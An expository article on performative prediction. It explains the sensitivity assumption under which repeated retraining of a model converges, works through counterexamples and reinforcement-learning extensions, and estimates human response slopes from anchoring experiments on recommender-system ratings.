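# Human responses and the sensitivity assumption behind convergence of repeated retraining

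## What must be true for repeated retraining to settle?

Performative prediction is the part of machine-learning theory that studies models whose predictions change what they predict. When a navigation app shows a road as clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. When a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. Machine-learning theory still mostly assumed a fixed source of data until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, built the model's influence into the mathematics.

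When companies see their data shift, they usually retrain by fitting a new model to the latest data and deploying it. If the old model caused the shift, the new one will probably cause another. Repeated retraining may settle on a model that further retraining doesn't change, or it may never settle. Whether it settles depends partly on the shape of the loss function and partly on how people respond, and engineers choose only the loss function.

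### A rating service and the basic terms

Suppose a film service shows users a predicted rating for each film, collects their ratings and retrains on them. In the simplest version, the model is a single number m, the predicted average rating on a scale from one to five stars. In this invented example, users who see m give an average of 2.1 + 0.3m stars. The 0.3 is the *response slope*, the change in the average outcome when the prediction rises by one unit. If the service starts by showing 4 stars, users give 3.3. The service retrains, shows 3.3 and gets 3.09, then shows 3.09 and gets 3.027. The predictions approach 3, where retraining would no longer change them because 2.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.

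A real service has a model with many parameters, which the theory collects in a vector θ. A data point z consists of a user's features (age, viewing history) and an outcome (the rating). The *distribution map* D assigns to each deployed model θ the distribution D(θ) of data that people then produce. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on data point z; squared error is a common choice. *Repeated retraining*, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, then follows the rule

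θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ with the smallest average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if G(θ) = θ, so that retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it induces. Each round of retraining fits a model to the latest data without accounting for the shift that the next deployment will cause, so retraining does not search for the optimal model.

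To state when retraining settles, one needs a measure of how far the data move. Perdomo and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance: the least average distance by which one distribution must move to become another. If one user in ten raises a rating by a star and the others change nothing, the distance is 0.1 star. The *sensitivity* ε of the distribution map is the largest such shift per unit change in the model's parameters. Formally, D is ε-sensitive if

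W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all models θ and θ′.

In the one-number film model, ε equals the response slope if all users shift their ratings in the same direction by the same amount. Otherwise, ε can be larger than the slope, but never smaller. Suppose everyone used to give three stars, and a new prediction makes half of them give four and the other half two. The average rating stays the same, but the earth mover's distance between the old and new ratings is one star.

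The two remaining constants describe the loss. *Strong convexity* γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

With γ = 0, the loss is convex but may have flat or straight stretches. *Smoothness* β is an upper bound on how fast the gradient ∇ℓ changes when either the parameters or the data change. For squared error on a single number, (y − m)², the gradient with respect to m is 2(m − y). It changes by 2 for each unit change in m or y, so γ and β both equal 2.

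### The convergence theorem and why it holds

Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues joins these pieces. If the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then for any two deployed models

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε < γ/β as well, repeated retraining converges from any starting point to a unique performatively stable model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, which is called the *contraction ratio*, ρ. When all users shift alike, the film service has ρ = 0.3, so its error fell from 1 star to 0.3 to 0.09.

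The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, with the models that retraining produces from them.

1. On the data that θ′ induces, G(θ′) has the smallest average loss, so the average gradient at G(θ′) is zero. (If the minimum lies at the edge of the permitted range, an inequality does the same job.)
2. Keep the model G(θ′), but replace the data with those that θ induces. The two distributions lie at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. Moving a data point changes its gradient by at most β times the distance moved, so the average gradient, which was zero, now has size at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
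3. On these new data the minimum is at G(θ), and strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from it. A point with a gradient no larger than βε‖θ − θ′‖ must lie within (βε/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ). The model G(θ′) is such a point, which gives the inequality.
4. If ρ is below 1, retraining brings every pair of models closer together by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one resting point and convergence to it from anywhere.

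The human response enters in step 2, where it pushes successive models apart. Curvature pulls them back together in step 3, and this pull is always stronger than the push when ε < γ/β. The steps need smoothness only with respect to the data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assume only that half of the smoothness condition when they state the theorem.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a biased coin, an example that also fits a film service where users vote thumbs up or thumbs down. Let X be +1 for fans of the genre and −1 for everyone else, and let the model predict a thumbs-up with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference in taste and εθX is the influence of the prediction. Under squared error, retraining turns θ into μ + εθ, so the stable model is μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε).

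Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. If predictions had no influence, 70% of fans and 30% of the rest would approve. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25, where the service predicts 75% and 25%. Those predictions are exactly right because the service has widened the gap between the groups. The optimal model has θ = 0.333. It predicts 83% approval among fans when only 77% approve, yet its average squared error is about 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions make users within each group behave more alike, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. Convergence also doesn't make the result good for users. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers.

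### Where the guarantee breaks

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may not converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. Their first counterexample uses a loss with no curvature, βyθ, which is a straight line in θ. The range of θ is −1 to 1, and people respond with y = εθ. If ε is 0.01 and retraining starts at θ = 0.5, the outcome is 0.005. Because this is positive, the loss is smallest at θ = −1, and retraining jumps there. The outcome is then −0.01, so the line slopes the other way and retraining jumps to 1. The model alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Making ε a thousand times smaller would not help, since any nonzero slope puts the minimum at an edge of the range. A stable model does exist at θ = 0, but retraining finds it only by starting there.

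No service would train on that loss, but a milder version of the problem is common. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that squared error and log loss are in general not strongly convex at each individual data point. Squared error for one user is flat in any parameter direction that leaves that user's prediction unchanged. Engineers can restore curvature with a penalty on large parameters, as Perdomo and colleagues do in their simulations, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a heavy penalty can remove the meaningful equilibria along with the instability. However, the proof uses curvature only after averaging over users, so a varied population can supply the curvature that no single user's loss has, provided that the population stays varied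 under every model the service might deploy.

A kink in the loss, where the gradient jumps, can also make retraining cycle forever, even when curvature is strong. Even with a well-behaved loss, retraining can fail to settle once ε reaches γ/β. In the film service, suppose every user gives the same rating, −0.6 + 1.2m, limited to between one and five stars. Three stars is still a stable prediction, but a service that starts at 3.1 moves to 3.12, then 3.144, and drifts upward until it sticks at five. If it starts at 2.9, it drifts down and sticks at one. If users instead react against the prediction and give 6.6 − 1.2m, a service that starts at 3.1 moves to 2.88, then 3.144, and the swings widen until it alternates between one star and five. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, because ε measures the size of a response but not its direction.

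Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that no analysis can guarantee a faster rate than εβ/γ for retraining on the latest data alone, because on some problems the error shrinks exactly that slowly. Other methods do not solve the problem in general either. Anagnostides and colleagues show that for ρ only slightly above 1, finding a stable model to matching precision is in the worst case as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which no efficient algorithm is known. These worst-case results establish that some response with a given ε prevents retraining from settling, but retraining may still settle for a particular population with the same ε, as it did in the drift to five stars.

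In all of these smooth examples, a stable model existed and the difficulty was reaching it. If the response has a jump, there may be no stable model. Continuity normally guarantees one, by an argument from 1954 that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute to Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, to Herbert Simon. In a square with the prediction along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, any continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome it causes. This is true however steep the curve is.

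Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome jumps as the model changes, and retraining never settles. The model θ is a number between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. For example, users might all like a film if the service predicts that fewer than half of them will, and all dislike it otherwise. A service that predicts 0 observes 1, retrains to 1, observes 0, and retrains to 0, so its predictions alternate forever. No prediction equals its own outcome, so no stable model exists. The response also has no finite sensitivity ε, because two models on either side of ½ can be arbitrarily close while their outcomes differ by 1.

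This is a *threshold response*, one that stays the same until the model passes some point and then jumps. With a jump, stability is still possible but no longer guaranteed. If the same users were conformists, all liking the film once the prediction reached ½, then 0 and 1 would both be stable and retraining would stop after one round at whichever was nearer. Farina and Perdomo note that jumps are common wherever institutions act on a cut-off. They show that, however people respond, there is still a *stable mixture*, a random choice among several models such that no single fixed model would have done better on the data the mixture produced.

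### Systems that act in sequence

A service that repeatedly chooses what to show a user makes decisions as well as predictions. Reinforcement learning describes it with states (what the user has watched so far), actions (which film to offer), rewards (the rating or the viewing time) and transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action). A policy assigns actions to states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards and transition probabilities are fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both depend on the policy, as they would if a recommender gradually changed what its users enjoy and what they click on afterwards.

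The object they track is the policy's *occupancy measure*, the expected number of times that each state and action occur together, with later occurrences counting for less. Writing κ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1,

d(s, a) = the expected sum, over steps k = 0, 1, 2, …, of κᵏ whenever the system is in state s and takes action a at step k.

With κ = 0.9, a pair that is certain to occur at step 0 and step 2, and never again, has an occupancy of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The sensitivity assumption then comes in two parts. For any two occupancy measures d and d′,

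‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖,

where r_d is the table of rewards and P_d the table of transition probabilities that the policy brings about. Users may change how much they value a film, and where they go after watching it, but only at a bounded rate as the mix of states and actions changes.

A stable occupancy measure exists whenever ε_r and ε_p are finite. To make retraining reach one, Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on d, which gives the objective the curvature it otherwise lacks. The penalty must be large relative to both sensitivities, the number of states and the length of the horizon. The resulting policy is stable for the penalised problem and approximately stable for the original one. The proof is harder than in the prediction case because a change in transitions alters which occupancy measures are possible, so the feasible set changes along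 with the objective. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such assumptions strong and hard to verify, and adds that a single stable policy may not exist without them.

### The claims about people inside the theorem

In Theorem 3.5, β and γ are properties of the loss function that an engineer can compute or change. The theorem's assumptions about people are all contained in the distribution map and its constant ε. There are several of these assumptions, and they can fail independently.

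The response must have no memory. The map D takes only the current model as input, so the same model must induce the same data whenever the service deploys it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe this as an environment that reacts to each model as if it were the first, and they point to a companion assumption that the data have finished shifting before the next round begins. Users who have spent a year with inflated scores would have to react to today's score exactly as they would have a year ago. If their response instead depends on their present condition, and therefore on earlier models, it is *stateful* and calls for a different theory.

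The sensitivity assumption also rules out any response that jumps at a threshold, however small the jump, because no finite ε can accommodate one. Suppose users give an average of 3.52 stars when the prediction is below 3.5 and 3.48 when it is 3.5 or above. The service then has no stable model, and retraining alternates forever between predicting 3.48 and 3.52, a difference of four hundredths of a star that nobody would notice. Even the smallest jump removes the guarantee, but the practical damage in a case like this grows with the size of the jump. Evidence that people react to cut-offs is therefore enough to put a case outside the theorem, but it gives little indication of how badly retraining will go.

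The response must be weak, meaning that ε is below γ/β. A response without jumps can still be too strong. The users who answered with a slope of 1.2 responded smoothly, but they still drove the predictions to the end of the scale. The threshold depends on the loss as well as the people, so the same population can satisfy the condition for one training objective and violate it for another.

Finally, all of this must hold for every pair of permitted models, including models that nobody will ever deploy, because sensitivity is a maximum over the whole range of permitted parameters. An experiment that compares two models measures one ratio of data shift to model change, which, sampling error aside, gives a lower bound on ε. Such experiments can refute the condition if they find a large enough ratio, but they can't prove it, however many small ratios they find. In practice, if retraining never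 leaves some region of models, the response only needs to be weak and smooth throughout that region.

Even that is difficult to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, and experiments in the field use either simulated responses or real data with an invented response added. The theorem also measures distance in parameters, as if users reacted to a model's exact internal numbers, when most of them see only its output. Khorsandi and colleagues instead measure distance between predictions, which is closer to what an experimenter could vary. But their version also replaces the earth mover's distance with another measure of shift and bounds the gradient's size instead of its rate of change, so its constant is not interchangeable with ε.

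## How weak does the human response have to be?

Theorem 3.5 guarantees convergence when ε is below γ/β, but psychology papers don't report ε. Suppose a trial shows some users a predicted rating of 3.5 stars and others 4.5, and the second group's ratings average 0.3 stars higher. The trial compares only the average ratings of two groups, whereas ε is a maximum over every pair of models and compares whole distributions.

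### Why a trial does not give ε

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data shift per unit of parameter, so its value depends on the parameter's units. Suppose the film service stores its prediction in tenths of a star, so that θ = 35 stands for 3.5 stars. Its users behave as before, with a response slope of 0.3, but ε falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The curvature of the loss, γ, falls from 2 to 0.02, and β, the change in the gradient when a rating moves by one star, falls from 2 to 0.2. The contraction ratio is still 0.03 × 0.2/0.02 = 0.3. A value of ε can therefore be interpreted only together with the β and γ of the same model.

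Even the ratio can depend on the units if β must also bound how fast the gradient changes with the parameters, as in the original definition of smoothness. If the service stores its prediction in units of ten stars, ε is 3 and γ and β are both 200. The ratio is then 3 and the guarantee no longer holds, although the service and its users are the same.

Most models also have features, and ε then depends on the size of those features too. Suppose the service predicts a rating of θx, where x is the number of similar films a user has watched. Raising θ by 0.01 raises the prediction by 0.01 stars for a user with x = 1 and by a full star for a user with x = 100. If ratings follow the displayed prediction with a slope of 0.3, ε is about 0.3 in a population where x is near 1 and about 30 in one where x is near 100, even though both populations respond to the prediction in the same way.

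A trial with two conditions also misses the worst case. The 0.3-star difference in the invented trial is an average over a one-star change in the prediction. Ratings might stay flat until the prediction reaches 4.0, rise by the full 0.3 between 4.0 and 4.1, and then stay flat. The slope there would be 3, so ε would be at least 3, but the measured average would still be 0.3. And if the two conditions are a ranked feed and a chronological one, there is no numerical distance between models to divide the difference by.

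### The response slope as a measurable substitute

For squared error, there is a simpler condition that uses only quantities an experiment can estimate. Let the service show everyone one number m, and let the average outcome be μ + sm, where s is the response slope and μ is the average that a displayed prediction of zero would produce. The number with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so retraining gives

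mₜ₊₁ = μ + smₜ.

A stable prediction m* must satisfy m* = μ + sm*, which gives m* = μ/(1 − s) unless s is exactly 1. Subtracting this equation from the one above gives

mₜ₊₁ − m* = s(mₜ − m*).

Each round multiplies the error by s, so after t rounds the error is sᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when s is between −1 and 1.

The speed of convergence varies greatly within that range. Five rounds of retraining leave 0.2% of the starting error when s = 0.3 and 59% when s = 0.9. Reducing the error to 1% takes four rounds in the first case and 44 in the second, so a company that retrains monthly would need four months in the first case and almost four years in the second. Over four years, people's tastes would change for many other reasons, and the service would probably never reach the stable prediction described by the theory.

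The slope is negative when people's response works against the prediction, as when drivers fill a road that their navigation app shows as clear. With s = −0.9, the error shrinks as slowly as with 0.9 but changes sign every round, so the app would predict too little traffic one week and too much the next. At s = −1, the error would keep alternating at the same size.

The slope condition can hold when the condition on ε fails. Suppose half of the users raise their ratings by 1.5 stars for each extra star of prediction and the other half lower theirs by 0.9. The average slope is 0.3, so a service that shows everyone the same number converges quickly. But ratings move up or down by an average of 1.2 stars for each star of prediction, so ε is 1.2 and Theorem 3.5 does not guarantee convergence. The two conditions differ because ε includes every movement in the data, while a single number fitted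 by squared error depends only on the average rating.

The result reverses if the service can tell the two halves apart and predicts for each separately. The error for the first half then grows by a factor of 1.5 each round until the prediction reaches an end of the scale. An average slope from a trial is therefore enough for a service that shows everyone the same number, but a personalised service needs the slope for each group its model can distinguish.

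The same reasoning extends to ordinary linear regression, as long as predictions influence only the outcomes and not the features. If every user has slope s, each retraining turns the parameter vector θ into θ₀ + sθ, where θ₀ is the vector training would find if predictions had no influence. The size of the features cancels out, so the beginners and the enthusiasts, whose ε differed a hundredfold, both give a factor of 0.3. If slopes differ between users, retraining still converges when every slope lies between −1 and 1 by some margin, because the factor in each direction is a weighted average of the users' slopes.

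Real responses may not follow a straight line. On a curve, the slope at the stable prediction determines whether small errors shrink, and a steep stretch elsewhere matters only if retraining moves the prediction into it. The slope is also a poor guide for other losses. A service that trained on absolute error, for example, would predict the median rating, which can move quite differently from the mean. Still, experiments on ratings can measure these slopes, and interpreting them does not require knowing a model's parameters.

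### How strict the formal bounds are

Perdomo and colleagues tested their condition in a simulation of credit scoring. They took 18,357 borrowers from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a logistic regression to predict default from ten features. The simulated applicants could change three of these features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. After each deployment, the simulation changed these features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the vector of the model's weights on them. If having more open credit lines raised the predicted risk of default, applicants closed some, and ε determined how many. Whether each borrower defaulted stayed the same as in the dataset.

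A penalty on large parameters gave the loss a curvature γ of 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. The smoothness β was at least 2, so the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. Perdomo and colleagues tested values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and only 0.01 met this condition. Retraining still settled within a few rounds for the small values, including 1, which is at least 37 times the limit. It failed to settle when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, it settled at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100. They also tested a method that takes a single gradient step per round. It converged for the small values of ε, although all four values exceeded its theoretical limit of at most 0.007.

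The simulated response explains part of this gap. Every applicant moves by the same amount, so the people who will default stay as far from the others as before. A logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept could fully offset such a shift by changing only its intercept. Retraining would then settle within two rounds for any ε. Theorem 3.5 can't account for this, because ε measures how far the data move, not whether the movement matters for the prediction.

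These simulations treated the dataset as the entire population. For a company that sees only a sample of new data in each round, the corresponding theorem requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the previous limit. The sample size it requires also rises steeply with the number of variables. With ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies that size by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

The bound for systems that act in sequence is much stricter. With a quadratic penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² on the occupancy measure d, Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

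λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − κ)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and κ is the discount factor. The number of actions does not appear in the bound. A small system might have 10 states, 2 actions and κ = 0.9, with fixed transitions (ε_p = 0) and rewards that respond very weakly (ε_r = 0.01). The bound is then 12 × 31.6 × 0.02/0.0001, so λ must exceed about 76,000.

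A penalty of that size is far larger than the reward. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − κ) = 10. The occupancies of the 20 state-action pairs add up to 10, so the penalty is smallest when each of them is 0.5, and even then it is about 190,000. To maximise reward minus penalty, the system chooses the feasible d closest to r/λ, where r is the table of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, r/λ has length at most 0.00006, so the rewards can move the chosen d by no more than that. The resulting policy is stable mainly because the rewards it should be learning from have almost no effect on it.

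The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a real system may not need such a penalty. In this example, a direct argument shows that a much smaller one is enough. Because the transitions are fixed, the feasible set is the same in every round, and the closest points in it to two targets are never further apart than the targets. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two occupancy measures by at most ε_r/λ. Any λ above 0.01 guarantees convergence, and λ = 0.02 at least halves the distance each round. The general theorem also covers transitions that respond to the policy, and its constants remain large even when the transitions are fixed. Missing the bound by a factor of a million would therefore not be evidence that retraining will fail.

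### Sensitivity to predictions instead of parameters

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, defined sensitivity in terms of predictions a year before Khorsandi and colleagues did. They measure the distance between two models f and f′ by the average squared difference between their predictions, ‖f − f′‖², and require that

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε_χ‖f − f′‖².

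The left side is the *chi-squared divergence*. For each possible data point, it takes the change in probability, squares it and divides by the original probability, and then it adds up the results. The subscript in ε_χ distinguishes this constant from ε. Retraining converges if

√(Cε_χ) × M/γ < 1,

where γ is now the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction, M is the largest possible slope of the loss, and C limits how much the mix of features can change. (C equals 1 if the features don't change at all.)

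The main gain is that the loss no longer has to be convex in the parameters. A neural network's loss almost never is, so Theorem 3.5 doesn't cover neural networks. But squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, however complicated the network. If mixing any two permitted models gives another permitted model, retraining converges to unique predictions. Neural networks of a fixed size don't have this property, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that, under a condition twice as strict, retraining them converges to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. This neighbourhood is smaller when the network can better approximate the ideal predictor.

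The drawback is a stricter measure of how much the data shift. If every user moves from 3.0 to 3.1 stars, the earth mover's distance is 0.1 but the chi-squared divergence is infinite, because no one gave 3.1 stars before. The same problem rules out the simulated loan applicants, whose features move to values that were not in the dataset. Mofakhami and colleagues also prove that they can't simply go back to the earth mover's distance. In their counterexample, people's features move very little, but the model's predictions change so steeply with those features that retraining alternates between two models forever, however small the sensitivity is.

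Suppose a film service predicts the probability of a thumbs-up, and the actual probability is 0.35 + 0.3f when the service displays f, so approval ranges from 35% to 65%. For an outcome with two values, the chi-squared divergence is the squared change in probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is the original probability. The worst case is at p = 0.35 or 0.65 and gives ε_χ = 0.09/0.2275, or about 0.40. With half the squared error as the loss, γ, M and C all equal 1, and the bound on the factor is √0.40, or 0.63. For a less popular film, with an approval probability of 0.05 + 0.3f, the worst case is at p = 0.05 and the bound rises to 1.38. Because this is above 1, the theory no longer guarantees convergence. In both cases the response slope is 0.3, and retraining actually multiplies the error by 0.3 each round. This version of the theory comes closer to what an experimenter can vary, but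 its bound is still loose, especially where some outcomes are rare.

Assuming sensitivity to predictions instead of parameters may also not go far enough. Mofakhami and colleagues argue that none of the major applications justifies assuming sensitivity to parameters, and that in many of them people react to decisions based on predictions. A loan applicant may learn only that the bank has refused the loan, without seeing the predicted risk, and a tiny change in that risk can turn an approval into a refusal.

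### Why simulated convergence is not evidence about people

The loan applicants in the credit simulation respond smoothly because Perdomo and colleagues wrote a smooth response into the program. They assumed that an applicant's benefit falls linearly as the model's score rises, and that the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change. Under these assumptions, the best response is x − εθ. The program computes each response from the original features, so earlier changes don't carry over. The simulator is now part of WhyNot, a software package for research on causal inference, where ε is a setting with a default value of 0.1. Its documentation includes a disclaimer that the package's simulators "are not intended to be realistic models of the world".

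Other experiments work similarly. Mandal and colleagues tested their method in a grid world where one agent retrains and a second reacts through what they call a smooth response function. *Performative Prediction made practical*, from ICLR Blogposts, uses a pricing example in which demand falls linearly as the price rises.

Mofakhami and colleagues used a less tidy response with the same credit data. Their model rejects an applicant with probability f + δ, where f is the predicted risk and δ is a constant. The program then replaces a rejected applicant's changeable features with those of another applicant picked at random. Their guarantee for neural networks requires δ to be above about 0.67, so the model must reject every applicant at least two times in three, whatever risk it predicts. Retraining a small network settled at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, consistent with the guarantee. Most of the replacement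 happens regardless of the prediction, so the model has little influence on the data.

Such simulations are useful for checking an algorithm and for finding out how loose a bound is, which the credit simulation did well. But a simulation that converges because its programmers chose a smooth, weak response gives no evidence that human borrowers respond smoothly or weakly. The real data in these experiments don't show how borrowers respond either, because they describe borrowers before the simulated model existed.

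### What a direct measurement would need

A film service could measure how its users respond to predictions by keeping its model but adding −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 or 0.5 stars to the predictions it displays. Five versions, unlike two, would let it see whether ratings change with the displayed prediction in a straight line, along a curve or in something close to a jump. It would assign users to versions at random, so that differences in ratings reflect the version rather than the kind of user who received it. If users can see one another's ratings, the service would have to assign whole communities to versions, because otherwise the experiment would miss part of the population-wide response.

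The service should also keep every rating, not only the averages. The averages give the response slope, but computing the earth mover's distance between two versions' ratings requires the full distributions. For each pair of versions, the service would divide this distance by the difference in displayed predictions. For a model that consists of a single number, the largest of these ratios estimates a lower bound on ε.

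Sampling noise limits how small a difference between versions the service can usefully test. With 10,000 users per version and ratings that typically vary by about a star, the average ratings of two identical versions would differ by about 0.01 to 0.02 stars by chance. If the displayed predictions differ by 0.25 stars, this noise adds less than 0.1 to the ratio. If they differ by only 0.01 stars, the noise can push the ratio above 1 even when users don't respond at all. A trial of this size could therefore detect a large jump but couldn't rule out a small one.

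Finally, the experiment has to run for several rounds. The service could bring back an earlier version after a few months and check whether it still produces the same ratings. If the ratings have changed, but those in a group whose version never changed have not, the response is probably stateful.

The service could also test convergence directly over repeated rounds by starting two random groups on different predictions, say 2.5 and 4.5 stars, and retraining each group's model only on that group's ratings. With a response slope of 0.3, the gap between the two models would shrink from 2 stars to 0.6 after one round and 0.18 after two. With a slope of 0.9, it would still be 1.62 stars after two rounds. The service could calculate the contraction from these gaps without knowing ε, β or γ, but the result would hold only for the models in the test.

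## How far do people's ratings follow the prediction they are shown?

MovieLens, a website that recommends films, is a real counterpart to the invented film service. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked its members to rate films that they had already rated. The site showed some of the films with a predicted rating, which the researchers had randomly raised, lowered or left alone. According to a summary in Sami's (2009) university lecture, *Explanations and Interface Variations*, members repeated their old rating about 60% of the time, and more often when they saw an accurate prediction. When the prediction was too high or too low, their new ratings moved in the same direction.

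These members were rating films from memory, so they may have relied on the prediction because they had forgotten what they thought. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, largely avoided this problem by having people rate programmes and jokes immediately after watching or reading them. Their three laboratory experiments tested for *anchoring*, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little away from it. The experiments also varied the displayed prediction by known amounts, so we can calculate a response slope.

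### Three experiments on programmes and jokes

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode, which none of them had seen before. Most read that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5, but the researchers had made these numbers up. Viewers who saw 4.5 before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78. A control group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22. A difference of 3 stars in the prediction therefore moved the average rating by 0.70 stars, a slope of 0.23.

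Another 60 viewers read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Their averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each group had only about 30 people. The gap was 0.45 stars smaller with the tentative wording, but the standard error of that reduction, estimated from the spread of the ratings, is about 0.35 stars.

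The second experiment used a real recommender system and 197 new participants. For each person, the system picked an unseen programme that it predicted the person would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. It then displayed either its actual prediction or a number 1.5 stars higher or lower. *Rating drift* is the person's rating minus the system's original prediction. Drift averaged 0.40 stars after a raised prediction and −0.12 after a lowered one, so ratings rose by about 0.17 stars for each star added to the displayed prediction. Drift averaged 0.13 after an accurate prediction and 0.14 in a control group that saw none, so showing accurate predictions made no detectable difference.

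Two levels of error cannot show whether ratings change in a straight line or in a jump. In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes, from which the system learned their tastes, and then 40 more with a prediction beside each. Ten of these predictions were accurate. The researchers shifted the other 30 by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars up or down, with five jokes at each level. As the shift rose from −1.5 to +1.5 stars, average drift was −0.53, −0.41, −0.23, −0.20 (no shift), 0.07, 0.28 and 0.53 stars. On average, each star of shift moved ratings by 0.35 stars. The researchers tested each participant's ratings for curvature and found no significant departure from a straight line. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), therefore calls the effect "continuous and linear".

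That description fits the averages, but an individual's response can't be continuous, because participants could answer only in half-stars. Someone might give 3 stars for any prediction up to some point and 3.5 beyond it. The average can still rise smoothly if people switch at different points. The tested shifts were also half a star apart, so the experiment could have missed a jump of a few hundredths of a star between the tested points. The results do make a large jump in the average unlikely within this range, and they are the closest thing here to a direct check of smoothness.

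### The display changes the slope

The size of the effect depends on how a service displays its prediction. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven displays of predicted ratings for jokes, including precise numbers, stars, graphical bars and a binary signal. The researchers again raised or lowered the system's real predictions, this time by 1 star, and all seven displays shifted people's ratings. The gap between the raised and lowered conditions was 0.80 stars for precise numbers and 0.45 for the binary signal, according to the paper's appendices. The table converts these gaps, and those from the earlier experiments, into slopes.

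| Experiment | Difference in prediction (stars) | Difference in average rating (stars) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy episode, confident wording, prediction before viewing | 3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Comedy episode, tentative wording | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various programmes, real recommender | 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, seven levels of shift | 3 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| Jokes, precise number (2019) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
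| Jokes, binary signal (2019) | 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The binary signal had the smallest average effect on ratings of the seven displays, but it fits the convergence theorem's sensitivity assumption worst. As the underlying prediction rises, the signal stays the same until it flips. If people respond to the signal at all, their ratings of that joke must jump at that point, so the assumption fails for every finite ε.

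Other experiments by the group suggest that the number itself produces much of the effect. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*, found no discernible bias when people saw only a list of top recommendations, but they did find bias when the list included predicted ratings. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* (2016), the average rating from other users moved people's ratings about as much as a personalised prediction did. When people saw both, the effect was no larger, and the personalised prediction tended to dominate.

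These results limit how far the slopes apply to other services. A streaming service that shows a row of films without scores may cause little anchoring, but it still influences which films people watch and therefore which ones they rate.

### What these slopes mean for retraining

All the average slopes in the table are well within the range from −1 to 1 in which a one-number model trained on squared error converges. Even with the highest slope, 0.40, only 1% of the starting error remains after five rounds.

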